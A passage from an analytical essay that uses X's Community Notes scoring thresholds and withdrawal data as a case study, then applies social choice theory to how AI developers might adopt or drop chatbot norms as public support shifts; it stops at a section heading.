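A note is not a norm, however. It concerns a single post and matters mainly for the few days in which people read that post, while a norm covers a whole class of requests for as long as it is in force. Withdrawing a note also costs X almost nothing, and nobody has built a product that depends on it. The switching cost is therefore much smaller than for a norm, which by itself would justify a narrower band. (AI tools now write many of the notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight of them wrote half of all the visible ones. People still do the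 rating.)

### How ratings become a score

In the pilot version, X showed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that volunteers tended to approve of notes by people on their own political side, so the count partly measured which side had more raters. X replaced this count with a bridging algorithm, which looks for notes that people with opposing views find helpful.

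A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm tries to predict the rating that person $u$ gives note $n$ by adding four terms:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous this rater is compared with others. The last term represents agreement within a camp. Each rater has a position $f_u$ on a single scale, which the algorithm infers from past ratings, and each note has a position $f_n$ on the same scale. If the two positions have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score, which is the support signal in this system.

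If everyone on the positive side rates a note 1 and everyone on the negative side rates it 0, a large $f_n$ can account for the pattern, so $i_n$ stays low. If both sides rate it 1, no value of $f_n$ accounts for the approval and $i_n$ has to rise. The fitting procedure also penalises large values of $i_n$ five times as heavily as those of $f_n$, so it attributes approval to camp loyalty wherever possible.

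### Publication at 0.40 and withdrawal below 0.39

A note becomes public when $i_n$ reaches 0.40, and it loses that status only when $i_n$ falls below 0.39. To become public, it must also have a position between −0.5 and 0.5 and pass several other tests. For example, X (2025) sets a higher threshold for a note if an unexpected number of raters mark it as incorrect. Since late 2025, a second scoring model with its own threshold has also been able to publish notes with few ratings.

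The band is therefore 0.01 wide. Because the algorithm refits the whole model every hour, a note's score can shift slightly even when nobody new has rated it, and the band stops a note at 0.398 from vanishing for that reason. But it doesn't take many new ratings to cross it. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the score behaves as though each note started with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If the other terms stay fixed, one more rating changes the score of a note with $k$ ratings by

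$$\frac{e-i_n}{k+10}$$

where $e$ is how far the rating exceeds what the rater would give a note with no merit and no slant.

Suppose that baseline is 0.5, so $e$ is 0.5 for a "helpful" rating and −0.5 for a "not helpful" one. The median published note in Laprevotte's data has 57 ratings. If a note with that many ratings scores 0.40, one more "helpful" rating adds 0.0015 and one more "not helpful" rating subtracts 0.0134. A single "not helpful" rating is therefore enough to take the note below 0.39, and it would take nine "helpful" ratings to offset it. If the note had 1,000 ratings, it would take twelve more "not helpful" ratings to bring it below 0.39. A band of fixed width protects a note with few ratings much less than one with many, and it also gives less protection to a norm that depends on a small panel.

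A "helpful" rating can lower a note's score. A rater whose baseline is 0.7 can exceed it by only 0.3, so their rating pulls down a score of 0.40.

The calculation simplifies the real system, which re-estimates every term each hour and would attribute part of a one-sided reaction to $f_n$. Even then, the note can be disqualified if its position goes beyond 0.5.

### The waiting periods and the two-week lock

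X also delays notes before they appear. At the start of 2025, it held only notes that a separate statistical model predicted would lose their status, for an extra 30 minutes. On 3 March 2025, X raised the maximum wait to 180 minutes and introduced a minimum of 30 minutes for every note. It did this to collect more ratings first, so that fewer notes would appear briefly and then vanish. Later that month, X allowed the longer wait to end as soon as the model predicted that the note would last, and added sudden bursts of ratings to the model's inputs. By November 2026 the wait was between 30 and 60 minutes, according to Laprevotte.

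This is a persistence requirement that applies only to publication, and it also delays good notes. Under the March 2025 settings, the model could delay up to 60 per cent of the notes that would have kept their status anyway, compared with 25 per cent before. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that notes already appear 26 hours after the post on average, so an extra half hour adds little. A three-hour delay could matter more for a note that was ready while people were still sharing the post.

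X locks a note's status two weeks after the note is written. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025), X announced this rule in January 2023 and applied it retroactively to older notes. The lock ends any switching, but it also makes path dependence permanent. If two notes both score 0.395 at two weeks, but one reached 0.41 earlier and is still public while the other never got past 0.399, the first will stay up and the second will never appear.

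### How many published notes disappear

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to July 2024. Only 43,782 of them appeared in public, and 13,202 of those (30.2 per cent) later lost their status.

Other counts are somewhat lower. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that 20.6 per cent of 6,757 posts with notes had a further change of status within 48 hours. Bloomberg put the share of notes removed after publication at 26 per cent, according to MediaPost's *Journalists Make Up 'Backbone' Of Community Notes On X*.

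Notes disappeared most often from posts about health or politics, and from posts by verified users and people with many followers. Notes on science and the economy disappeared less often. Chuai and colleagues also found that notes disappeared more often from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning ones. In Bloomberg's sample of 2,674 notes about Russia and Ukraine, more than 40 per cent disappeared, including 229 of the 392 on posts by Russian officials and state media.

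Readers lost less than these figures suggest, because notes often disappeared after most people had seen the post. In the 48-hour study, 93.4 per cent of views after a note first appeared came while a note was showing. The effect of losing a norm is not limited in this way, because people keep making the requests it covers.

A note that appears and then disappears has reversed only once, so it has not yet oscillated. Chuai and colleagues mention that notes can regain their status but don't count how many did. Their figure therefore shows that published judgements are unstable, but not how often they go back and forth.

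### What publication does to the ratings

To find out whether publication itself changes how people rate a note, Chuai and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the trend after it. They counted each note's ratings in 15-minute intervals, from four hours before it appeared to four hours after, and fitted

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1T+\beta_2D+\beta_3DT$$

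plus a constant for each note. $Y$ is the outcome, $T$ is the number of intervals since publication (negative beforehand), and $D$ is 0 before publication and 1 after. The existing trend is $\beta_1$, the sudden jump at publication is $\beta_2$, and any later change in the trend is $\beta_3$.

They also compared each rater's past ratings with those of the note's author. Raters with similar views supplied 26.5 per cent of the ratings in the eight-hour window, raters with opposing views supplied 7.9 per cent, and raters in between supplied the rest. The table shows the jump at publication. Net approval is the number of "helpful" ratings minus "not helpful" ratings in each 15-minute interval.

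| Jump at publication | Notes that stayed up | Notes that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | +17.3% | +89.5% |
| Net approval, all raters | +0.154 | +0.503 |
| Net approval, similar views | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| Net approval, views in between | +0.070 | +0.287 |
| Net approval, opposing views | −0.011 | −0.083 |

The notes that disappeared gained more net approval than the notes that survived. This can happen because a note near 0.40 may need nine new supporters to offset one critic, and because the algorithm attributes much of the support from the note author's own side to camp loyalty. The change among opponents is only −0.083 per interval, but that adds up to one vote every three hours, and one vote can be enough to cross the band.

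Chuai and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without some of these ratings, using a copy that reproduced the actual status of 99.8 per cent of notes. When they left out the post-publication ratings from both similar and opposing raters, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially, while those of the surviving notes fell slightly. When they left out only the opposing raters' ratings, the scores of both groups of notes rose, with a larger rise for the notes that had disappeared.

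Removing critics will usually raise a note's score, so the informative result is the difference between the two groups. Chuai and colleagues report the changes in score but not how many notes would have stayed above 0.39, so their claim that opponents play a substantial role in the disappearances is plausible but imprecise.

The timing of publication also complicates the result, because the algorithm publishes a note when people on both sides have approved of it, often just after opponents have been unusually favourable. Their approval would probably fall somewhat afterwards even if publication had no effect. But the timing can't easily explain why the number of ratings jumped, or why similar raters became more supportive at the same moment.

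It is also hard to say whether the opponents were wrong. Chuai and colleagues think ideology is the more likely explanation, partly because opponents turned against notes that cited high-quality sources. But similar raters warmed to notes with low-quality sources almost as much as to notes with high-quality ones (0.155 versus 0.161), so they don't seem to have been judging quality either. The data can't separate personal bias from honest disagreement or coordination, and a larger audience may also have noticed real errors.

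The 0.01 band can absorb small hourly movements in a score, but not a lasting shift caused by publication. Waiting before publication helps only if early ratings allow the model to predict the full public reaction, which hasn't begun yet. In the 48-hour study, the median change of status came 15.5 hours after the note appeared, long after even a three-hour wait would have ended. Both sets of findings may overstate the present problem. Chuai and colleagues' data end in July 2024, eight months before X lengthened the waits, and the rate of disappearance may have fallen since.

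### Campaigns to remove notes

Some of the down-rating is organised. Reporters at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism searched the messaging service Telegram for people asking others to rate notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a case from March 2025, in which an account called Shadow of Ezra posted on X that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note disputing this became public about three hours later. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day the note lost its status.

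The Tow Center found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and another. The timing fits a successful campaign, but the article doesn't establish how many subscribers could rate notes or how many did. Since notes often disappear without any known campaign, this one might have disappeared anyway.

Tests suggest that small campaigns can work. Laprevotte estimates that under X's present rules a single established account could suppress 24.4 per cent of the notes it targeted. Truong and colleagues simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes to see how much deliberate misrating the whole system could withstand. X's filter removes raters who keep disagreeing with the consensus. In the simulation, it worked while saboteurs were few. When they made up about 12 per cent of raters and consistently marked helpful notes down, they shifted the consensus itself, so the filter stopped catching them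 and no helpful note got through. One Telegram channel would probably supply far fewer than 12 per cent of all raters, but a campaign against a single note needs only a large share of that note's raters.

### What a wider band would cost

If X kept the publication threshold at 0.40 but withdrew a note only when its score dropped below 0.30, notes would be harder to remove. On the same assumptions as before, a note with 57 ratings and a score of 0.40 would stay up through eight more "not helpful" ratings and be withdrawn at the ninth, whereas now it is withdrawn at the first. This would stop a few determined opponents from removing a note, though perhaps not a channel with 160,000 subscribers.

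The price is that some wrong notes would stay up longer. Let $q$ be the share of wrong notes among those that the wider band would keep, and suppose that keeping a wrong note does $c$ times as much harm as losing a correct one. The wider band is worth having if

$$q<\frac{1}{1+c}$$

If keeping a wrong note is four times as bad, fewer than a fifth of the rescued notes may be wrong.

None of these studies measures $q$, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. If the notes that a wider band would keep were equally accurate, the wider band would be worthwhile unless a wrong note did at least 49 times as much harm as an accurate note did good. But notes that lose their status are probably worse than average. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the share of published notes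 that were unhelpful ranged from 7 per cent, when every rater rated every note, to almost 80 per cent, when the notes were highly polarised. Political notes are more likely to disappear, so the higher figure may be closer for many of the notes that a wider band would keep.

The closest thing to a trial is Laprevotte's own proposal. His rule publishes a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X published earlier, and if it passes some extra safeguards. The rule never withdraws a published note, which amounts to an infinitely wide band. Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 and found that the rule would have published 35,945 notes that X did not.

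He judged the quality of the extra notes by ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, whereas ordinary raters come across a note through a post in their own feed. About a third of the extra notes published before the two-week lock no longer met the rule's standard when the lock came. Random raters called those notes helpful 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 91.0 per cent for the extra notes that still met the standard and 90.8 per cent for the notes X itself published. Never withdrawing a note therefore lowered quality, but not disastrously. However, a note that most people find helpful may still be inaccurate, and most of these extra notes had never scored 0.40.

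The proposal also makes one kind of manipulation harder and another easier. When Laprevotte added his rule to X's existing one, a single account could suppress 5.6 per cent of its targets, down from 24.4. But five accounts working together could get 17.7 per cent of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0. Lowering only the withdrawal threshold would make bad notes harder to remove, though no easier to publish.

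X's public data would allow a more direct test. A researcher could take every note that reached 0.40, recalculate its score hour by hour, and record when it would have come down with a withdrawal threshold of 0.39, 0.35 or 0.30. Ratings from random users, left out of the score, could then show how good the notes were that a lower threshold would have kept up. Professional fact-checkers would also have to check a sample, because $q$ is about accuracy.

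The researcher could also compare notes whose lowest score was just above 0.39 with notes that fell just below it. The two groups should be nearly equal in quality, but only the second group was withdrawn, so later differences between them would show the effect of withdrawal. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* describes a similar comparison at the upper threshold. Contributors whose first note scored just above 0.40 were 5 per cent more likely to write another than those whose first note scored just below it.

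A replay cannot show how publication changes the ratings, a serious limitation that Laprevotte acknowledges in his own replay. A note that stays up under a wider band keeps attracting opponents who, in the real data, lost interest when it disappeared, so the replay would probably overstate how many notes the wider band saves. X could settle this by randomly assigning new notes to different withdrawal thresholds. Every status locks after two weeks, so the first results would arrive within a month.

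## Why two thresholds favour the norm adopted first, and what can be done about it

On X, one note can be public and another hidden even though both now have the same score, because only the first scored higher in the past. Likewise, one of two norms with the same score can be in force while the other is not.

Suppose developers in Canada and Australia each survey their own country about a norm against chatbots imitating dead relatives. Both adopt the norm when support rises above 55 per cent and drop it when support falls below 45 per cent. Support is now 52 per cent in both countries. In Canada it fell from 56, so the norm is still in force and the chatbot refuses. In Australia it rose from 44, so the norm is not in force and the chatbot agrees. The chatbots behave differently only because support used to be higher in Canada than in Australia.

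The objection to the two-threshold rule is that nothing in the current evidence justifies treating Australia and Canada differently. If the surveys were exact and support stayed at 52%, the difference would last forever. With weekly polls of 1,000 people, sampling error would end it, because an Australian poll would overstate support by enough to trigger adoption after 35 weeks on average. A Canadian poll would fall below 45% only about once in 4,000 years. But a developer can hardly defend the rule by pointing to errors in its polls, and better polls would make the difference last longer.

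### What simple majority has that the band lacks

A theorem about voting makes the objection precise. Write each person's vote as 1 for the norm or −1 against it, and let $f$ be the rule that turns a list of votes $v$ into a result, which is 1, −1 or 0 for a tie. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered four conditions:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
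- It doesn't matter who casts which vote.
- If everybody switches sides, the result switches too, so $f(-v)=-f(v)$. This condition is called neutrality.
- A vote that changes in favour of an option never moves the result away from that option, and it breaks a tie in the option's favour.

Simple majority meets all four conditions, and no other rule does.

The two-threshold rule is not neutral between keeping a norm and withdrawing it. Suppose 52 of 100 Canadians favour an adopted norm and 48 oppose it, so the norm stays. If all of them switched sides, a neutral rule would withdraw the norm. The two-threshold rule would keep it, because the 48 now in favour are still above the withdrawal threshold of 45.

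In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List (2003) call a rule an asymmetrical special-majority rule if it requires a larger majority for one option than for the other. The two-threshold rule combines two such rules, and the norm's history determines which one applies. With 100 people, a norm in force stays in force unless its opponents outnumber its supporters by more than 10, and a norm not in force stays out unless its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than 10.

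A defender could reply that the band favours neither refusing nor permitting. If everybody had held the opposite view at every past survey, and the norm had started in the opposite state, today's result would also be the opposite. But the rule still favours earlier opinion over later opinion.

Similarly, when appeal court judges split evenly, the lower court's decision stands. Goodin and List defend this practice because it favours no particular outcome, only a separate decision process that has already dealt with the case. This defence is weaker for a norm, because the lower court heard the same case, whereas the Canadians who gave the norm 56 per cent support may have answered before anyone had used such a chatbot. And if support has been between the two thresholds since the start, no survey ever decided the matter, and the rule simply keeps whatever the developer happened to choose.

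The band also gives a minority a veto. Forty-five people out of 100 can keep the incumbent norm against the other 55. Goodin and List prove that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat both options alike and also pick a winner whenever the votes are unequal. They think a veto can be justified when a minority has distinctive interests that a majority might override. But the band gives the veto to whoever likes the incumbent. If a developer has not yet adopted a norm against helping stalkers, the people who oppose that norm hold the veto, rather than the people whom stalkers follow.

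Whether neutrality is desirable depends on the kind of decision. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008) calls neutrality hard to dispute in elections but allows that constitutional amendments might need overwhelming support. AI norms resemble both in some ways. People build habits and products around them, as they do around a constitution, but most of them were never ratified by a large majority. Goodin and List hold that whoever wants unequal treatment must justify both the inequality and its size.

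### Protection against going round in circles

One argument for protecting the incumbent is that simple majority can itself cause endless switching when a norm has three or more versions. Suppose a chatbot could refuse to imitate dead relatives, imitate only those who recorded their consent, or imitate anyone. People divide equally into three groups with these preferences:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
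|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse | Consent only | Anyone |
| B | Consent only | Anyone | Refuse |
| C | Anyone | Refuse | Consent only |

Two thirds of people (groups A and B) prefer "consent only" to "anyone", two thirds (A and C) prefer "refuse" to "consent only", and two thirds (B and C) prefer "anyone" to "refuse". This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. A developer who always switched to the version that a majority preferred to the current one would cycle through all three forever, even if the surveys were perfect and nobody changed their mind.

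Requiring more than two thirds support for any change would prevent a cycle among three options. Nobody's ranking can agree with every step of a loop, so each person supports at most two of the three steps, and at least one step has the support of two thirds or less. With $N$ options, the same argument gives a threshold of $1-1/N$, which is 90 per cent for ten options. MacIver (2017) points out in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* that no fixed supermajority therefore prevents cycles in general.

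Under some conditions a smaller majority is enough. If options lie along a single line, such as from strict to permissive, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, then the median person's favourite beats every other option by simple majority. This no longer holds when options differ in several ways. For such options, *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which the mean voter's favourite is unbeatable if any change needs 64 per cent of the vote. Roughly, preferences have to gather around a centre rather than split into distant camps.

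This is the best mathematical argument for a supermajority, but it gives limited support to the band. A norm that is either in force or not has only two versions, so it cannot cycle. Opinion is also most likely to split into camps on contested moral questions. And a 64 per cent rule protects other incumbents as well as the mean voter's favourite. In the example with three groups, a 70 per cent requirement would end the cycle by keeping whichever version came first, even though two thirds of people would prefer a particular alternative.

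A much smaller requirement may prevent most cycles. *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules* (Balasko and Crès, 1997) calculates the share of all possible preference distributions that produce cycles, and finds that cycles become rare once a change needs more than 53 per cent. Real publics' preferences are not random draws from all possible distributions, so the figure is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a developer worried about cycles has little reason to go beyond thresholds of 47 and 53 per cent.

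### What courts gain from following precedent

Common law courts deliberately follow earlier decisions, even ones they think were wrong, unless they have the power to overrule them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* examines several justifications for this, three of which could apply to norms.

One reason to favour the norm adopted first is equal treatment over time. If a chatbot refused somebody's request last year, it seems unfair to grant an identical one today. This reason is strongest when the earlier decision was one of several acceptable answers, because equality does not require anyone to repeat a mistake. For example, when somebody innocently buys stolen goods, some legal systems let the buyer keep them and others return them to the owner. Both people are innocent, so a legal system may have to pick one answer and keep to it. Support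 between 45 and 55 per cent could be a sign that a question has more than one acceptable answer, but people can also be evenly divided when one side is wrong.

Another justification is that people rely on earlier decisions. This argument can become circular, because an institution has to respect only legitimate expectations, and whether an expectation is legitimate depends partly on whether the institution usually follows its past decisions. A developer who announced that every norm was provisional would weaken users' claim to have relied on one. Reliance is also part of the switching cost, so a developer who has counted it there should not widen the band for it again.

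The remaining justification is predictability. Decision-makers make mistakes and disagree, and following precedent lets people predict what is likely to happen. This applies well to the band, because a business that knows the thresholds and the current norm can plan around a reading of 52, whereas under a single threshold of 50 the norm might change the following week. Unlike equality, predictability is at least sometimes a reason to follow even mistaken decisions.

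Courts, however, can avoid following a bad precedent in two ways that the two-threshold rule doesn't allow. A court with the power to overrule an earlier decision can do so if it thinks the decision was clearly wrong, however popular that decision is. A court can also distinguish a new case by pointing to a relevant difference that justifies another result, without implying that the earlier decision was mistaken. A developer could copy this second method. The Canadian chatbot could keep refusing in general but make an exception for relatives who recorded their consent, without waiting for support to fall below 45.

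A court that sets a precedent also hears arguments from both sides and explains its reasoning, so a later court can judge how much to trust the decision. A reading of 56 per cent comes with no explanation, so it is a weaker basis for binding later opinion.

### When preferring the incumbent is bias

People tend to favour an existing arrangement merely because it exists. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The customers were asked to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable service.

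If people answer questions about chatbots in the same way, support for the incumbent norm is already too high, and the band then protects it a second time. (The AI system may also win people over to the norm it follows, which would strengthen the incumbent further.)

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Someone who thinks that increasing and decreasing some quantity would both be bad should explain why its present value is better than those nearby. Suppose a developer opposes letting a chatbot give either more or less detail about drug doses. The present amount could be exactly right, but most amounts are not, so the developer needs a reason to think this one is.

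The test is designed for quantities that vary continuously, and philosophers disagree about how widely it applies. For a norm that is either in force or not, a developer can instead ask what people would choose if the history were reversed. Suppose a norm has the same support in Canada, where it is in force, as in Australia, where it is not. Someone who wants to keep it in Canada can be asked whether they would adopt it in Australia. If they would not, they are favouring whatever is already in place.

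That can be reasonable if switching is expensive enough. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system in the United States. Few people doubt that it is better, but introducing it might cost more than it is worth. They also warn that such costs are easy to exaggerate, because a society pays them once while the benefits are permanent.

In the earlier model of switching costs, a developer following the less supported norm loses 1 unit per week for each percentage point by which support differs from 50, and a switch costs $K$. At 52 per cent, the Australian developer loses 2 units a week. With a $K$ of 18, it would recover the cost of switching in nine weeks if support stayed at that level, so waiting makes sense only because support might fall again.

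The cube-root formula also gives the $K$ needed to justify a given band. If support typically moves by 1 point a week, a half-width of 5 requires a $K$ of about 83. If it typically moves by only 2 points a year, the required $K$ is about 1,080, which means accepting a norm that is one point on the wrong side for almost 21 years to avoid one switch. Few norm changes can do that much harm. A developer with thresholds of 45 and 55 would therefore have to justify most of the width by polling error, which larger surveys could reduce.

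Bostrom and Ord's other test accounts for switching costs without calculating them. They imagine a poison in the water supply that threatens to lower everybody's intelligence, and a permanent treatment that can exactly offset it. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, so people will become cleverer than they originally were. If nobody would then want to undo the treatment, that suggests it would have been good even without the poison.

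A similar case could arise with a chatbot. Suppose a faulty update makes it too reluctant to discuss drug doses, and the developer adds an instruction that restores the old level of detail. A later update removes the fault, so if the instruction stays, the chatbot will give more detail than it ever has. If the developer would leave the instruction in place, that is a strong reason to think the chatbot should have given more detail from the start. Users have to adjust to the same change either way, so the effort of adjusting can't explain why the developer would accept more detail now after rejecting it before.

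Risk can also be a reason to keep the incumbent norm, but only when the likely losses from changing it are larger than the likely gains. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone does not favour the incumbent, because a change may also turn out better than expected. Where wrongly permitting is worse than wrongly refusing, lowering both thresholds protects the refusal in both Australia and Canada.

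### Whether later opinion is better

The harm from the band also depends on whether the early norm or the new majority tends to be mistaken. If early norms are worse on average than their replacements would be, delay tends to prolong mistakes. But if new majorities often reflect passing enthusiasm, delay keeps the developer from following them.

Suppose new majorities reach 52 per cent, and a share $p$ of them last. The band delays each lasting one by 35 weeks on average, at 2 units a week, which costs 70 units. Suppose also that it blocks all the others, and that following one of those would bring no benefit and cost two switches, or 36 units with a $K$ of 18. The band is worth having if

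$$36(1-p)>70p$$

which means that $p$ must be below about 34 per cent. If the old norms do twice as much harm as the model assumes, the limit falls to about 20 per cent. If following a passing enthusiasm does as much harm as the two switches it causes, the limit rises to about 50 per cent.

Nobody has measured $p$ for AI norms. Early norms may look bad in retrospect, because developers write them before they know how people will use a system, and Anthropic expects parts of Claude's constitution to seem misguided later. In American opinion on same-sex marriage, where the majority lasted, the band from 45 to 55 would have delayed the norm by 30 months. But later opinion is not always wiser, as the users who liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o showed.

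A wide band doesn't necessarily filter out mistaken norms. Prohibition and women's suffrage both won the approval of three quarters of the American states. Repealing Prohibition then required the same approval, so the rule that had made this mistake harder to adopt also made it harder to correct.

### Four possible remedies

A developer could reduce the incumbent norm's advantage in at least four ways. The table shows what each would do in Canada and Australia if support stayed at 52 per cent and the surveys measured it exactly.

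| Rule | Canada (support fell from 56) | Australia (support rose from 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 45 and 55 | Norm stays | Norm never adopted |
| Stronger evidence for the first norm | Norm stays | Norm never adopted |
| Band that narrows over five years | Norm stays | Norm adopted after three years |
| Review every two years | Norm stays | Norm adopted at the next review |
| Both sides presented while support is in the band | Both sides presented | Both sides presented |

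### Stronger evidence for the first norm

A developer can at least choose the rule's starting state carefully. If true support is 52 per cent, a poll of 1,000 people has a one-in-ten chance of showing a majority against the norm, while a poll of 10,000 has about a one-in-30,000 chance. The larger poll costs more, but the developer needs it only once.

How large a majority should the first norm need? Goodin and List derive an answer from Condorcet's model of a jury, which assumes that one option is really better and that each person independently has the same chance $p$ of choosing it, where $p$ is above one half. To be confident to a level $c$ that the majority is right, starting from even odds, the winning side must lead by more than

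$$\frac{\log(1/c-1)}{\log(1/p-1)}$$

votes. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, a lead of 8 votes gives 95 per cent confidence. If each is right only 51 per cent of the time, the lead must be 74 votes.

The required lead does not depend on how many people vote. A lead of 74 votes is a majority of 53.7 per cent among 1,000 people but only 50.4 per cent among 10,000. If the model is right, a fixed threshold of 55 per cent therefore makes little sense as a standard of proof for large surveys. But people who read the same news and argue with each other do not judge independently, and their shared mistakes don't cancel out in a larger sample. People also dispute whether moral questions have correct answers.

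Better evidence at the start only prevents a norm from becoming the incumbent by accident. It would not help with the Canadian and Australian chatbots, because the developers based both norms on readings that were sound at the time. Gathering it also takes time, and a developer has to do so when people know least about the system. People surveyed before launch can only imagine talking to a copy of a dead relative.

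### A band that narrows

Another option is to protect a norm less over time. Let the half-width of the band be 5 points just after a switch and fall steadily by 1 point a year. After $t$ years the adoption threshold is $55-t$, so steady support of 52 per cent passes it just after three years. The withdrawal threshold rises at the same rate, and after five years both thresholds are 50. When the norm changes, the half-width returns to 5.

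The narrowing band still limits how often the norm can switch. If no reading is more than $x$ points from 50, switches are at least $5-x$ years apart. But weekly polls of 1,000 people sometimes miss by several points. If true support is exactly 50, the narrowing band produces a false reversal about every 22 months, compared with once in 24 or 25 years for a fixed band from 45 to 55.

Averaging a year's polls fixes most of this. The standard error falls to about 0.2 points, so steady support of 52 per cent still passes the threshold after three years, while support of exactly 50 per cent causes no switch for more than four years. If the narrowing also stops at a half-width of 1 point, false reversals almost disappear, and the rule permanently blocks only majorities of 51 per cent or less.

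This remedy removes protection from old norms, on which more people may rely. An opposing campaign could wait until the band was narrow. It might be better to start narrowing the band only when the yearly average crosses 50 against the incumbent, and to reset it if the average crosses back. An old norm would then have its full protection against a sudden shift, but a majority that lasted three years at 52 per cent would still prevail.

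### Review as if no norm were in force

A developer could instead keep the fixed band but set it aside every two years. At each review, it would ignore its current norm and adopt whichever norm had majority support in a large survey. The Canadian and Australian chatbots would then follow the same norm after their next reviews, and even a small majority would wait at most two years for its preferred norm.

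The drawback is that the norm would be less stable when opinion is evenly divided. With support at exactly 50 per cent, each review is equally likely to go either way, however large the survey, so the norm would change about once every four years. Campaigners would also know when to campaign. Choosing the date at random, or averaging surveys from the whole preceding year, would make campaigns harder to time.

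People also find it hard to ignore a norm they know is in force. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, participants chose how to invest an inheritance. An investment became much more popular when the question presented it as one they already held, even though changing would have cost almost nothing. A review survey should therefore describe both norms without saying which is current. Many users will know anyway, so this reduces the bias without removing it.

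Ignoring the incumbent completely would mean ignoring real switching costs. The developer could first choose the better norm and then ask whether the improvement is worth one switch. With a switching cost $K$ of 18, a 2-point lead that lasted until the next review would be worth about 208 units, so the cost would rarely change the decision unless the lead was tiny or unlikely to last. Announcing reviews in advance would also reduce the cost, since businesses would know not to build anything that depended on the norm lasting beyond the next one.

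### Presenting both sides

The last remedy removes the incumbent's advantage inside the band. The chatbot follows the norm when support is above 55 per cent, does not follow it when support is below 45, and presents the arguments for both sides in between. Goodin and List call this a symmetrical special-majority rule, because either side needs the same large majority to win. It satisfies neutrality but leaves some questions undecided even when one side has more votes.

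Their example is a drug that might relieve a mild complaint and might have mild side effects. The state licenses the drug as a treatment if it is 90 per cent certain that the drug works, and bans it if it is 90 per cent certain that the drug does more harm than good. Otherwise shops may sell it as a folk remedy without official approval.

The drug example works because there is a middle course. A chatbot also has one when somebody asks for an opinion on a disputed question, since it can describe the disagreement and leave the person to decide. But when somebody asks it to do something, it must either do it or refuse. If a widow asks to talk to a copy of her husband and the chatbot explains the arguments for and against, it has refused. Goodin and List quote the political scientist Douglas Rae, who challenged readers to find a way of postponing a decision on legal abortion that they could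 explain to a pregnant woman.

A chatbot might also spend years in the middle state. If it followed the share of all Americans who call themselves "pro-choice", it would have presented both sides since 2022. That may be the right behaviour on abortion, but it means a slim majority never gets the norm it prefers.

The middle state is also a deadband without memory, so small fluctuations at its edges would still change the chatbot's behaviour unless each edge had separate entry and exit points. For example, the chatbot could start following the norm above 56 and return to presenting both sides only below 54. This would bring back some path dependence, but only for readings between 54 and 56 or in a matching range around 45. The two possible behaviours would also differ less than refusing and agreeing do.

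When a chatbot has to act, the developer needs another way to settle the question. Goodin and List suggest leaving the decision to a lower level of government, which for a chatbot could mean the business that deploys it or the user. This does not work for norms that protect third parties.

They also suggest deriving an answer from principles that have wider support. Suppose people agree that chatbots must not deceive the bereaved, and that imitating a dead relative deceives them. It seems to follow that a chatbot should refuse to imitate one. This can go wrong if each statement needs only a simple majority. If a third of people accept both statements, a third only the first and a third only the second, each statement has two-thirds support, but only a third of people accept the reasoning for refusing.

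If more than two thirds accept each of two premises, more than a third must accept both, so fewer than two thirds can consistently reject the conclusion. Goodin and List's general rule is that each premise in an argument with $s$ statements, counting the conclusion, needs the support of more than $(s-1)/s$ of the people. With four statements, the threshold rises to three quarters. The method therefore suits only short arguments from principles that hardly anyone disputes, and even then a smaller majority may dislike the result.

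## When an AI's norm changes the public opinion it measures

A chatbot that follows public opinion may also change it, much as a furnace changes the temperature its thermostat measures, although the chatbot isn't supposed to. People may come to accept a norm because the chatbot they use every day follows it, or turn against it once they have to live with it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) calls this performative target shift, meaning that an AI system's actions can change the values by which people later judge it. A developer who sets thresholds based only on polling error and switching costs assumes that this doesn't happen.

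### When people come round to the norm

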